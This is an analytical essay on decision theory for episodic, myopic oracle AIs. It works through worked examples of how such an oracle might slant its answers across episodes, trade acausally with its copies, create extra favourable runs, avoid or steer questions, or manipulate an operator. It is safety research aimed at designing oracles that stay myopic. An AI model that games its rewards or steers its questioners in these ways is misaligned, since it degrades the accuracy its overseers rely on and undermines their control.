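Xu and Hubinger suggest that the agents in their games are "too smart", and propose looking for a "dumb decision theory". An agent using it would betray exact copies of itself in a prisoner's dilemma. It would cheat on acausal trades (deals between agents that can't communicate and act on predictions of each other) and would be unable to commit to keeping them. It would always think it knew who it was, and would refuse counterfactual muggings. It would never switch to a different decision theory or build an agent that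 used one.

They think causal decision theory meets the requirements about copies, deals and muggings, and may meet the one about uncertainty. They think it fails the last requirement, because a causal agent earns less than an updateless one on many problems and so would choose to change itself.

That worry seems weaker for an agent that cares only about the present episode. In the button game, an agent that made its successor refrain from pressing would help only the agent after that successor. A one-episode agent has a motive to change itself only if the change benefits it before the episode ends, for instance because a predictor is about to inspect it.

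The requirement that the agent think it knows who it is may be harder to meet than it looks. A commenter on the post points out that an agent could be quite sure it is in a simulation. Designers would need it to believe something much more specific, roughly that humans built it and that nobody arranged those humans for a purpose, and the commenter doubts that anyone can shape an AI's beliefs so precisely. The commenter also estimates that giving an AI a dumb decision theory would be about as hard as aligning it.

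To handle an agent's uncertainty about who it is, Xu and Hubinger point to a published design that plans with only the most probable model of the world. Such an agent ignores a 10% chance that it is somewhere else. But another comment notes that if the agent thinks it is probably in a simulation, the same rule makes it act as though it were certainly in one.

### An agent that chooses a policy for each episode

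*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes and mathematically analyses a design called BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. BoMAI needs far too much computation to build as defined. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its text on a screen and types back observations and rewards. The episode ends when the operator leaves. By then BoMAI has received all its rewards for the episode, so influence over the outside world can't raise them.

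An episode has $m$ steps. At the start of episode $i$, BoMAI takes the whole history so far, $h_{<i}$, and picks the most probable world-model $\hat\nu$. It then picks the policy with the highest expected reward in that model (in some episodes, a human mentor chooses the actions instead, so that it can learn):

$$\hat\nu^{(i)} = \arg\max_\nu w(\nu \mid h_{<i}), \qquad \pi_i^* = \arg\max_\pi E^{\pi}_{\hat\nu^{(i)}}\left[\,\sum_{j=0}^{m-1} r_{(i,j)} \,\Big|\, h_{<i}\right].$$

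Here $w$ is the probability BoMAI gives each world-model, and $r_{(i,j)}$ is the reward at step $j$ of episode $i$. BoMAI chooses a whole policy at the start and then follows it, which sounds like updateless choice.

Wei Dai made the same point in a forum discussion of the design. He concluded that the operator could enter one total reward at any point in the episode, which would remove BoMAI's incentive to keep the operator in the room. Michael Cohen replied that "updateless" was a reasonable word for this, but that BoMAI was not updateless in Dai's sense. An agent that is updateless in that sense considers that others may predict its policy and respond to it directly. BoMAI calculates as if its policy affects the world only through the acts it takes. On that assumption, choosing the best policy at the start and choosing the best act at each step are the same causal calculation. Cohen added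 that he had not thought about this before and could easily be wrong.

He seems to be right about BoMAI, but his condition alone would not be enough for the sales oracle. Nobody predicts or simulates that oracle, so its policy also affects the world only through its answers, yet the policy it chooses in advance differs from the one it would choose when acting. BoMAI meets a further condition, which is that it maximizes the same quantity, the total reward of episode $i$, at every step of its plan. The sales oracle maximizes the average over ten questions when it ranks policies, but would maximize a single score if it chose again at question 5.

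The result therefore depends on when the prior is taken, and there are cases between the extremes. A sales oracle might choose a new policy at the start of each block of questions, taking account of which block it is in but not which question when it ranks policies. It then slants every answer except the last in each block. The total is 7.8 with one block of ten, 7.6 with two blocks of five, 7.0 with five blocks of two, and 6.0 with ten blocks of one, which is BoMAI's arrangement. Choosing a policy in advance is harmless here if the oracle already takes account of which episode it is in, even if it doesn't yet know the question.

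A commenter, cousin_it, asked whether the agent in episode 117 might see that it is in a game with the agents of episodes 116 and 118, trade rewards with them acausally, and so behave as though it had a long-term goal. Cohen answered that BoMAI is a causal decision theorist. This does rule out the trade, because a causal agent treats what the agent in episode 116 does as fixed.

The definition of BoMAI gives a second reason, which would hold even if BoMAI reasoned evidentially. When BoMAI chooses in episode 117, the history $h_{<i}$ already contains every action and reward from episode 116, so its choice gives it no new evidence about them. Episode 118 comes too late to raise the rewards of episode 117. An agent that fixed one policy for all episodes before the first began would have neither safeguard.

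Another commenter, Erick Ball, worried that a causal agent might build agents with a different decision theory. Dai answered that BoMAI cares only about the current episode and already chooses its policy for the whole of it, so he saw no reason for it to want a change. He added that BoMAI can act only by sending text to the operator, who can't build anything without leaving the room and ending the episode. He allowed that it might in principle create such an agent in the operator's mind by manipulation, but said it could then just get the operator to enter the maximum reward.

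### The driver who cannot count exits

Planning and acting can also seem to conflict when the agent's goals don't change. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a driver in a bar who is planning his way home. The first motorway exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (4), and driving past both leads to a motel (1). The exits look the same to him, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

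If the driver can't randomise, his best plan is never to exit, which is worth 1. But when he reaches an exit, he reasons that he is equally likely to be at either one. Exiting is then worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, so he wants to abandon the plan, although he has learned nothing he didn't expect to learn.

Randomising improves the plan but doesn't remove the puzzle. If he continues with probability $p$ at each exit, the plan is worth $4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2$, which has a maximum of 4/3 at $p = 2/3$. Under this plan he reaches the first exit every time and the second two thirds of the time, so when he reaches an exit he should think it is the first with probability 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6. Piccione and Rubinstein then let him choose a new $p$ for this exit and any later one. The best value is now 1/3, and he would stick to 2/3 only if he were certain that he was at the first exit.

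Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that the considerations at the two stages differ, but that there is no paradox or inconsistency. The stages can agree if the driver changes only his present choice and takes his behaviour at the other exit as given. Exiting is then worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. If he continues from the first exit, he will go home with probability 1/3 and to the motel with probability 2/3, which is worth 2. Continuing is therefore worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, the same as exiting, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein reach a similar result when they treat the driver as a series of selves who act independently.

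This is causal reasoning. As *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) explains, turning off here doesn't change what the driver does at another exit that looks the same. This reasoning is paired with generalised thirding, a rule for beliefs that weights each position by how often the driver would find himself there. That rule gave the 0.6 above.

An evidential agent with the same beliefs can choose wrongly. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017), which concerns beliefs about one's own position, gives an example. An agent wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and on waking it can't tell how the coin landed. Left pays 5 on heads, and Right pays 2 at each waking on tails. Before the toss, the expected payoff is 2.5 for Left and 2 for Right. On waking, the agent gives heads a probability of one third. If it reasons evidentially, it also assumes that it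 makes the same choice at both wakings, so it values Left at (1/3) × 5 = 5/3 and Right at (2/3) × 4 = 8/3. It then prefers Right because it has counted the extra waking in both the probability and the payoff.

*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* pairs evidential reasoning with a different belief rule, generalised double halving, which doesn't give a world extra weight for containing more wakings. With the probability of heads at one half, the agent in the example would choose Left. But *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* also describes a more intricate case in which an evidential agent that keeps this probability at one half fails. The agent's choice in one situation is evidence about its choice in a very similar situation, even though it can tell the two apart. The evidential sales oracle is in a comparable position, since it knows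 that question 4 is not question 5 but still treats its answer to one as evidence about its answer to the other.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, ask how far causal reasoning with suitable beliefs can reproduce the policy that ranks highest from the outset. Their simplest case is Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take one or both of two boxes. One visibly holds $1,000, and the other holds either $1,000,000 or nothing, depending on what a predictor expects the agent to do. A causal agent normally takes both. But if it gives probability one half to being a simulation run by the predictor, it gives the same probability to its choice determining whether the other box is filled. Taking only the other box is then better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 in expectation. Any probability above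 about one in a thousand would be enough to make it the better choice.

They extend the idea to agents who merely resemble each other. Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora. Theodora takes a drug that erases her memory, so she makes her choice twice, and she counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea believes that if she cooperates with probability $p$, Theodora will cooperate on each occasion with probability $\tfrac16 + 2p^2 - \tfrac43 p^3$. This is exactly what would happen if, on each occasion, Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea, followed the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite otherwise. There would be six simulations across the two occasions and one real Dorothea, so Dorothea gives probability 1/7 to being the real one.

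Superrational reasoning about a twin becomes causal reasoning by an agent who is unsure which twin she is. Cooper and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a causal agent with such beliefs could always follow the policy that is best when chosen in advance, although she might also follow others. The main condition is that the other party's behaviour changes smoothly with the agent's own policy. If it can change abruptly, there are cases where no reasonable rule for forming these beliefs is always compatible with the best policy.

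These results leave less for updatelessness to explain, since an agent that updates can often still follow the plan it would have made at the start. But they assume that the agent cares about the same payoff at every point. The driver wants to get home whichever exit he has reached, and a simulated agent in Newcomb's problem takes one box only if it cares about the money the real agent will receive. An oracle that wants "my reward" may not care about the same payoff at every question. The sales oracle at question 5 also knows exactly where it is, so it has no uncertainty for a belief rule to address. A causal oracle there will slant its answer only if it counts the score on question 6 as its own.

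## What "my reward" can mean before the oracle knows its episode

The sum over ten questions came from taking the expected value of "my reward" over the episodes that might be the oracle's own. This makes sense only if "my reward" has a value before the oracle takes account of its position. An indexical reward $R_i(w)$ depends on both the episode $i$ and the world $w$, but an updateless oracle ranks policies by a single number $U(w)$ for each whole world. The instruction to care about "the reward for this question only" doesn't specify how to get $U(w)$ from $R_i(w)$.

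Three rules are easy to write down. If world $w$ contains $N_w$ episodes, they are

$$U_{\text{total}}(w)=\sum_{i=1}^{N_w}R_i(w), \qquad U_{\text{average}}(w)=\frac{1}{N_w}\sum_{i=1}^{N_w}R_i(w), \qquad U_k(w)=R_k(w).$$

The last of these takes the reward of one designated episode, number $k$, whichever question the oracle is answering. It is also possible that "my reward" has no value from the prior, which would make the oracle like the person in the pay queue who hasn't looked at their ticket.

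The total and the average rank policies identically when the number of episodes is fixed, but they can disagree once it varies.

### When an answer brings another question

Suppose a company asks the oracle a question. A plain answer scores 0.6, and the managers ask nothing further. Another answer scores 0.5 but leaves the managers with a doubt, so they ask a second question, on which the oracle scores 0.6. The second answer therefore leads to a total reward of 1.1 and an average of 0.55 per question. An oracle that maximizes its total reward gives this worse answer to get the extra question, while one that maximizes its average reward gives the plain answer.

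Under the total reading, the extra question is worth having if its score is above 0.1, the amount lost by giving the worse answer. Under the average reading, its score must be above 0.7, because (0.5 + 0.7)/2 = 0.6.

The average reading also has a problem, because an oracle that maximizes its average reward may want to avoid questions. Suppose a plain answer scores 0.9 and leads to a harder question that would score 0.5, while a vaguer answer scores 0.8 and ends the consultation. The plain answer gives an average of 0.7, so the oracle prefers the vaguer one. An oracle that maximizes its total reward would answer plainly, because 1.4 is more than 0.8.

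The total also depends on where the scoring scale has its zero. If the designers subtract 1 from every score, so that a perfect answer earns 0 and all others earn a negative amount, the plain answer in the first example totals −0.4 and the other answer totals −0.9. An oracle that maximises the total now prefers to hear no second question. This matches the contrast Rubi and Johannes drew between an oracle that maximises total accuracy and one that minimises total error. Shifting the scale moves every average by the same amount, so the ranking by average stays the same.

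### Extra runs that score better

In a forum discussion of counterfactual oracles, a commenter called Ofer considered an oracle that cares only about its loss in the current episode. Such an oracle might act to bring about many "luckier" copies of itself, which almost certainly score perfectly because, for example, they find the right value already stored or run on very reliable hardware. It would have reason to do this even if it didn't care about the copies, because it would raise the probability that the current run is one of them.

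Suppose an answer scores 0.5 in the original run and leads to nine extra runs that each score 1. The average is then (0.5 + 9)/10 = 0.95, compared with 0.6 for a plain answer. Even one extra run that scores 1 would be enough, since (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75. Under the average reading, an oracle can still gain by creating extra episodes, provided they score well.

| Reading of "my reward" | Plain answer | Worse answer, second question at 0.6 | Worse answer, nine lucky runs |
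|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.6 | 1.1 | 9.5 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| First episode only | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An oracle that updates is less exposed to this. If it reasons causally, it gains nothing by creating lucky runs, because this can't turn the original run into one of them. An evidential oracle that can't tell the runs apart might still be tempted, because choosing the answer that leads to copies is evidence that the copies exist and that it is probably one of them. If it checks for a stored value and finds none, it knows it isn't one of the copies that find one. The check makes no difference to an updateless oracle, because it has already picked its policy.

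The designers could reply that the extra runs aren't real episodes and shouldn't count. The average reading would then need a rule for which episodes to include, and choosing such a rule is a known difficulty in the philosophy of self-locating belief.

### What Sleeping Beauty would pay

Total and average can also disagree when chance alone sets the number of episodes. The standard example is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Armstrong (2017) turns into a question about prices in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, wakes on Monday and, if a fair coin landed tails, wakes again on Tuesday with no memory of Monday. Like the agent in the earlier gamble who woke once after heads and twice after tails, she can't tell on waking which day it is or how the coin landed. Each time she wakes, she can buy a ticket for £$x$ that pays £1 if the coin landed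 tails.

Philosophers disagree about what probability Beauty should give to tails when she wakes. Halfers say one half, because she already knew she would wake. Thirders say two thirds, because two of the three possible wakings follow tails. Armstrong sets the dispute aside, because neither answer determines what she should pay unless she also decides whether to consider what she buys on her other waking. His anthropic decision theory, which he calls the anthropic version of updateless decision theory, uses Beauty's utility function, the probabilities an outside observer would give, and the fact that identical agents in identical situations make the same choice.

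A total-minded Beauty, who adds up the gains of all her wakings, buys once after heads and twice after tails. From Sunday's point of view, buying is worth

$$\tfrac12(-x) + \tfrac12\cdot 2(1-x) = 1 - \tfrac32 x,$$

which is positive when $x$ is below 2/3. An average-minded Beauty divides the gains after tails by two, so buying is worth

$$\tfrac12(-x) + \tfrac12(1-x) = \tfrac12 - x,$$

and she pays up to 1/2. Armstrong gets from the Sunday plan to the waking choice by a principle of consistency over time. An agent can commit itself to a later decision unless its later self forgets the commitment or has different preferences. Beauty remembers Sunday, and on both the total and the average reading her preferences stay the same, so she follows the plan.

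The two prices come from different utility functions with the same even odds on the coin, though they look like the thirder's and the halfer's probabilities. An oracle's forecasts would differ in the same way. Suppose the designers ask "Did the coin land tails?" once after heads and twice after tails, and reward a stated probability $p$ with $1-(t-p)^2$, where $t$ is 1 for tails and 0 for heads. If the oracle can't tell the questions apart, it does best by stating 2/3 on the total reading and 1/2 on the average reading.

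If the questions are numbered, the oracle can tell which one it is answering. The designers always ask question 1, so tails will be the right answer to it half the time. A total-minded oracle gives tails a probability of 1/2, but an average-minded oracle gives it 1/3. After tails, the average includes a second question, so an error on question 1 counts only half as much as it does after heads, and the oracle leans towards heads. A halfer who learns that it is Monday also arrives at 1/3. With a fixed number of episodes, updateless choice gives the myopic answer as long as each reward depends only on its own answer. With a varying number, that condition is not enough, because an average-minded oracle can misstate the odds of a fair coin even on a question it knows the designers always ask.

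The average also depends on who else counts. Armstrong supposes that Beauty averages over $\Omega$ other people besides herself. Setting the average gain after tails, $2(1-x)/(2+\Omega)$, equal to the average loss after heads, $x/(1+\Omega)$, gives a highest price of

$$x = \frac{2(1+\Omega)}{4+3\Omega}.$$

This is 1/2 with no other people, about 0.57 with one and about 0.65 with ten, and it approaches 2/3 as the population grows. An oracle that averages over other systems' episodes as well as its own has the same sensitivity. In the example with the extra question, the worse answer adds one episode and 0.5 to the total. If the oracle also counts many other episodes, that answer raises the average whenever the others score below 0.5. Two other episodes scoring 0.4 each are enough, since the average is 0.475 with the extra question and about 0.467 without it.

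The readings can also favor different policies when the oracle is uncertain how long its deployment will last. Suppose the prior gives equal probability to deployments of 10 and 1,000 questions, and a certain style of answering lowers reward by 0.05 per question in the short deployment and raises it by 0.001 per question in the long one. The expected total rises by 0.5 × 1,000 × 0.001 − 0.5 × 10 × 0.05 = 0.25, so an oracle that maximizes total reward adopts the style, while the expected average falls by about 0.025, so an oracle that maximizes average reward rejects it.

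Armstrong gives an extreme example of this, in which a philosopher is unsure whether the universe is small and contains only him or large and contains a trillion trillion philosophers like him. If he is total-minded, he accepts bets on the large universe at a trillion trillion to one, because all of them would win there. Armstrong argues that accepting these odds is no stranger than maximising expected utility when the stakes are enormous and the probabilities tiny. For a total-minded oracle, unlikely worlds with very many questions can therefore dominate the choice of policy.

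### Why selfish agents are hard to place

The oracle's designers want something more like a selfish Beauty, who doesn't care about her other waking, than a total-minded or average-minded one. Armstrong compares selfish copies to two nationalists from different countries who both believe in "my country right or wrong". Their preferences conflict even though they use the same words. His consistency principle therefore doesn't cover selfish copies, and he needs a further principle, that agents should choose alike in two situations if both offer the same linked choices with the same resulting utilities.

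Even that doesn't determine the price, because "selfish" can mean at least two things. Armstrong uses a variant in which heads creates only one of two copies, Beauty or Snow White, with equal probability, and tails creates both. Beauty has to decide how to value the heads world in which only Snow White exists.

On what Armstrong calls physical selfishness, Beauty doesn't exist in that world, so nothing that happens there matters to her. Buying the ticket is worth

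$$\tfrac14(-x) + \tfrac14\cdot 0 + \tfrac12(1-x) = \tfrac12 - \tfrac34 x,$$

and she pays up to 2/3. On psychological selfishness, she values whichever copy exists after heads, because that copy has the same mind. The 0 becomes $-x$, buying is worth $\tfrac12 - x$, and she pays up to 1/2. Armstrong concludes that selfishness "is not a stable concept", since agents able to change their definition of it will have a motive to do so.

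*Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*, a forum post, considers the same gamble for total-minded, average-minded and selfish agents. In discussions of the problem, some participants replaced the selfish agent with an adviser who sits in one of two cells before the toss and cares only about the money in that cell. The adviser recommends paying up to 2/3, by the same calculation as for physical selfishness. This result depends on including the adviser whose cell stays empty after heads and who counts that outcome as 0.

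Suppose at most $M$ episodes could take place, and each of the $M$ is equally likely to be the oracle's own, whether or not it takes place. If an episode that never happens counts as a reward of zero, the expected value of "my reward" is the expected total reward divided by $M$. Since $M$ is fixed, the oracle ranks policies by expected total reward. In the earlier example $M$ is 2, so the plain answer is worth 0.3 and the answer that brings a second question is worth 0.55.

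If the oracle instead assumes that its own episode takes place, and that it is equally likely to be any episode in the world, it ranks policies by the average. So the choice between total and average depends on whether "my reward" is zero or undefined in a world where "I" never get a question. The designers' reward function doesn't specify which, because it only scores questions that someone asks.

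### A utility function with no room for "me"

Wei Dai, who called his theory, UDT, incompatible with selfishness, takes the more radical view that it doesn't admit indexical values at all. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai (2023) writes that UDT "solves" the problem of such values by assuming them away, through the type of utility function it accepts. The function takes a whole history of the world as its input. An indexical value also needs a marker showing which agent in that history is "me", and the function has no place for one.

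Such an agent may still value some copies more than others, but the weights it gives them can't depend on which copy is choosing, whereas an episodic oracle's weights would have to.

Dai's second claim is that indexical values are not reflectively consistent, meaning that an agent with such values would want to change itself if it could. A comment under Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?* gives an example. You are about to be copied, and afterwards one copy will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. Beforehand you don't know which copy you will be, so you expect half a unit from the first option and a whole unit from the second, and you hope the chooser picks the second. But the chooser, if selfish in the same way, picks the first. An oracle faces a similar choice when deciding whether to slant its answer.

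In that post, Dai lists three ways to build a selfish agent. The first gives it a utility function over its own perceptions, as with AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises the reward it receives through its input channel. The second gives it a fixed utility function over the world that contains a detailed description of the agent itself. The third lets the utility function change as the agent learns. The agent starts out caring about everyone and, each time it observes something, stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

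He says that agents of the first and third kinds are not reflectively consistent, because both refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging. One commenter illustrates this with a simplified AIXI whose prior contains only two environments, one for each side of the coin. Once this agent learns that the coin landed tails, it rules out the heads environment. Other commenters doubt that anyone can pose the problem to the real AIXI, since AIXI considers only computable models of the world and is not itself computable.

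The third kind of agent is the closest match to what the designers of an episodic oracle want. In the sales example, it starts by caring about all ten scores. When it reads that it is on question 5, it stops caring about the other nine, and a plain answer is best for the score that remains. If nothing has bound it in advance, it answers plainly every time, for a total of 6.0. But before the first question arrives, it would like to commit to later answers that earn a total of 7.8, so its good behaviour depends on having no opportunity to make that commitment.

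Dai also asks what such an agent would do if it noticed its values shifting. An AI of the third kind would freeze its current values, becoming the second kind. A person might instead decide that the shifts were a mistake and rewind to earlier values. Rewinding to before the first observation removes the selfishness altogether. The sales oracle would care about episode 5 permanently if it froze its values at question 5, and would go back to caring about the sum over all ten questions if it rewound them. Dai doesn't say which is right, and he leaves open the option of keeping an "irrational" decision theory.

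A commenter on Dai's 2023 post, who was developing another formal theory of agents, thinks there is a right answer. In that theory, copies that exist at the same time value each other symmetrically. The commenter argues that committing in advance to care about one's copies is always sensible, so an agent that fails to do so is irrational, much like a person whose preferences reverse as a temptation gets closer. Dai replied that he still thought most of the problems he had listed were wide open.

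If the commenter is right, the designers are asking the oracle for a kind of irrationality, which it may lose as it gets better at reasoning about its own choices. If Dai is right that the question is open, the designers can't rely on the argument either way. In his 2023 post, Dai also asks where an agent's preferences between total and average are supposed to come from, if different approaches to self-locating belief amount to different preferences. Humans may have no good answer, but an oracle gets its preferences from its designers and training.

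### The bomb in the left box

The dispute over whether indexical values are mistaken is sharpest in a case from MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death, and taking Right costs you $100. A predictor that errs only once in a trillion trillion has already simulated you and put the bomb in Left because it predicted that you would take Right.

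Functional decision theory, a close relative of Dai's theory, recommends Left. If your reasoning leads to Left, it almost certainly led to Left in the simulation too, and then there would be no bomb. MacAskill finds this recommendation implausible. Under his principle of guaranteed payoffs, an agent certain about the outcome of each option should take the best one, which is Right because you can see the bomb in Left.

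Demski replies that the theory evaluates a choice using the probabilities at the start of the problem. On his view, complaining that you are now in the unlucky case is like complaining about a sensible bet after losing it. If burning to death is as bad as losing $B$ dollars, a policy of taking Left costs $10^{-24}B$ dollars on average and a policy of taking Right costs 100 dollars, so Left is better unless $B$ is above $10^{26}$.

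In the comments on the critique, Dai points out that the case doesn't specify what the simulated person sees. If the simulated person sees no bomb, they take Left, so anyone who does see a bomb must be in the rare case where the predictor erred. Updateless theory then recommends Right, as common sense does, because a policy can respond differently to seeing a bomb and not seeing one.

But suppose the simulation does show a bomb. Then a simulated agent and a real one see the same thing, and neither can tell which it is. An indexically selfish person can reason that a simulation ends as soon as it chooses, so the choice makes no difference to a simulated chooser, while a real person who takes Left burns. Right is therefore at least as good in both positions. An updateless agent still takes Left, because the simulated agent's choice determines what the real one finds. Dai writes that the theory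 "essentially forces an agent to be altruistic to its copies" and so can't give the answer that a selfish person finds obvious.

Another commenter objected that even a selfish person would want to commit to Left before opening their eyes, so taking Right would just result from failing to make a good commitment. Dai agreed about the commitment but imagined the person replying that they hadn't made one, and that Right is rational given their current values. He didn't know how to answer this unless someone can show that such values are wrong. The commenter agreed that the person would be rational to take Right.

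This reply deserves some weight because it doesn't depend on a mistake about probabilities or causes. The person accepts that a commitment would have been good for them on average, but points out that at the time it would have been good, "them" covered more than one possible position. The same reply applies to the sales oracle at question 5. Slanting would have been a good rule to adopt before it had a question, but it never adopted a rule, and it is now maximizing only its score on question 5.

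The commenter then suggested that the selfish person could adopt updateless theory from that moment on, with a utility function that counts only copies who saw the bomb without having committed. This would recommend Right. Dai accepted this but noted that the person would go from being indexically selfish to being selfish in a different and perhaps alien way, and might want to think for a long time before making the change.

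Another comment describes what an indexically selfish agent would want to commit to before it learns its position. The commenter says that in many simple worlds it would choose updateless theory with a utility function that sums its selfish utilities over all the positions it might occupy. This is the total reading of "my reward", reached by a different route. But the number of agents in these worlds has to be fixed. An agent might be able to either remain a single agent scoring 0.6 or become one of two copies scoring 0.5 and 0.6. If it cares about how well it will do, it would rather not be copied, but maximizing the sum would favor being copied, because 1.1 is greater than 0.6.

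In *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, a defender of functional decision theory concedes that the theory becomes "kind of incoherent" with indexical selfishness. He thinks every other decision rule does too, and answers that he isn't indexically selfish. Dai similarly sees little sense in giving an AI selfish values, so he doesn't think the restriction counts against updateless theory as an account of how AIs should decide. This seems reasonable for most AI systems, but the episodic oracle is an exception because its safety is supposed to come from an indexically selfish value.

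### Which readings give the sum

The person facing the bomb can decline to be updateless because nothing in their past obliges them to be. An oracle that updates on its question, and merely could have gained from an earlier commitment, can use the same defence, but an oracle whose designers or training made it choose policies from the prior can't. The second oracle doesn't need to make a commitment, because choosing from the prior already has the same effect. It also needs some $U(w)$ before it can rank anything, so we have to choose one of the readings of "my reward".

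On the total reading, the oracle always maximises the sum of reward across episodes, and it also has a reason to bring about more episodes. On the average reading, it maximises the sum when the number of episodes is fixed. When the number varies, it will still sacrifice reward in one episode for others, but it may try to prevent questions it expects to answer badly or create more runs it expects to go well. In the sales example, the number is always ten, so neither the choice of reading nor the dispute between halfers and thirders makes any difference.

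If "my reward" means the reward from one designated episode, there is no sum over episodes. But the same reward then counts at every position, so the oracle has no stake in its current question unless that question is the designated one or affects it.

If "my reward" has no value before the oracle knows its episode, the oracle has no sum of rewards across episodes to maximize, but it can still prefer to slant its answers. When ten copies answered in a ring, slanting raised every copy's score from 0.6 to 0.8. The oracle can prefer that policy without putting weights on episodes, because its reward is higher whichever copy it turns out to be. Where the copies' interests conflict, as with ten questions in a line, it can't rank the slanted policy against the plain one until it finds out which episode is its own. Once it uses that fact to choose, it is no longer updateless about which episode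 it is in, the one thing the designers needed it to take into account.

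## Naming the rewarded episode from outside

Designers can avoid the word "my" by naming the rewarded episode themselves. An episode label is a fixed description, such as a serial number, that picks out the same episode from every position, as "the holder of ticket 12" picked out the same person in the pay queue. A utility function that counts only the reward in one labelled episode gives each world a single number, as updateless theory requires. Whether it also brings back myopic answers depends on which episode gets which label, and when. A run is one occasion on which the oracle answers a question, so the ten sales forecasts are ten runs.

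### One label for every run

Suppose the designers give all ten runs the utility "the reward in episode 3". Run 3 answers plainly, because slanting would lower that reward by 0.1. Run 2 slants, because this raises the reward in episode 3 by 0.3 and lowers only the reward in episode 2, which its utility leaves out. Episode 3 then scores 0.9, the highest score possible.

The other eight runs no longer have an incentive to be accurate. Run 7 starts after the designers have scored the third forecast, so an honest estimate and a blank page earn it the same reward. If these eight runs happen to answer honestly, the ten scores total 6.2, but if their answers are worthless, the total is 1.4. Run 1 comes before question 3, so it can still influence the third score. If a bizarre answer to question 1 would raise that score by even 0.001, run 1 would give it, however badly the answer itself scored.

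A causal oracle that knows its question number also slants its answer to question 2, because it has the same goal at every position, so updateless choice is not the cause. With the indexical reward it answered all ten questions without slanting any of them, so for this oracle the shared label is worse than the indexical reward.

The designers could try to restore the incentive to answer the other questions accurately by drawing the rewarded episode at random and keeping the result secret. Each run then assigns every episode a one in ten chance of being rewarded. Slanting one of the first nine answers raises the expected reward by 0.1 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02, so even the causal oracle slants all nine. Each run again has an incentive to be accurate, but that incentive covers all ten forecasts.

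### A label for each run

The designers can instead give run 1 the utility $R_1$, run 2 the utility $R_2$ and so on, writing in each label before the run considers any policy. In effect, they have built ten oracles with different goals. Run 5 ranks its policies by the reward in episode 5 alone. If it takes the other runs' answers as given, slanting lowers that reward by 0.1 and brings no benefit, so it answers plainly. The other nine runs do the same, and the total is 6.0.

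Updateless choice is harmless in this design. Run 5 still ranks whole policies without using the question it has received, but its utility function already refers only to episode 5.

The label must match the question, however. If someone reorders the queue and the run labelled 5 receives question 4, it slants, because it wants question 5 to go well. Doubt about the order can be enough. Suppose the run gives probability $p$ to facing question 4 and $1-p$ to facing question 5. Slanting changes the reward it cares about by

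$$0.3\,p - 0.1\,(1-p) = 0.4\,p - 0.1,$$

so it slants whenever $p$ is above one quarter. An updateful oracle with an indexical reward doesn't have this problem, because "this question" always refers to the question it is answering.

### A label the program reads

Instead of preparing ten separate oracles, it would be easier to write one program that maximises the reward in the episode whose number is at the top of the page, and to print a different number on each page. A run that has read "5" seems to have the same goal as a run with the label 5 written into its program.

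Before it reads the page, though, the program doesn't know which number it will find. If it ranks policies at that point, it values each by the earlier weighted sum, with the number on the page in place of "my episode". With equal weights, it slants the first nine answers, for a total of 7.8. The goal now mentions a label, but "the number on my page" is still indexical, just as "my reward" is.

Even a strong expectation about the label gives little protection against slanted answers. Suppose the prior gives 91% to number 5 and 1% to each of the others. The program answers question 5 plainly, since 0.3 × 0.01 is less than 0.1 × 0.91. It still slants its answers to questions 1–4 and 6–9, because in each case the prior gives the next question at least as much weight as the current one.

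Demski's table of weights, which has a row for each decision and a column for each reward, makes the three designs easy to compare.

| Design | Weights behind the answer to question 5 | Answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same label, 3, for every run | all on episode 3 | slanted on 2, plain on 3, no preference elsewhere | depends on how ties fall |
| Own label, written in before policies are ranked | all on episode 5 | plain on all ten | 6.0 |
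| Label read after policies are ranked | one tenth on each episode | slanted on 1 to 9, plain on 10 | 7.8 |

Only the design that writes a separate label into each run gives every decision its own row. The label must therefore be fixed before the point from which the oracle scores policies. Where the label is stored doesn't matter. A program can take the label from its input and still answer plainly if it reads the label and sets up the matching utility function before ranking policies.

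That order may not hold if the program can plan before it reads the page, because with equal probabilities it would then have an incentive to commit to the policy worth 7.8. The designers therefore need a program that either doesn't plan before it has its label or can't carry out the plans it makes.

### Asking for total accuracy

If the result will be a sum anyway, the designers could explicitly give the oracle the utility "total accuracy on all questions". This utility function contains no "my" and is the same at every position. It also removes the conflict between the oracle's plan and its later choices. A causal oracle with this goal slants the first nine answers, as the updateless oracle does, and has no reason to wish it had committed to a plan earlier or to change its values later.

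The designers can at least predict the oracle's behaviour without settling any dispute about decision theory or self-location. But they have given up myopia, so the oracle has an incentive to influence which questions people ask and how many. Rubi and Johannes consider alternatives including weighted averages of accuracy, matching the oracle's internal model to the actual world, and maximising accuracy without influencing the number of questions. They expect all of these to give the oracle a reason to steer the world towards questions that suit it.

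Whether the company should mind depends on how slanting affects things other than the scores. The steadier plan may suit the company or reduce its sales, and total accuracy doesn't measure this difference.

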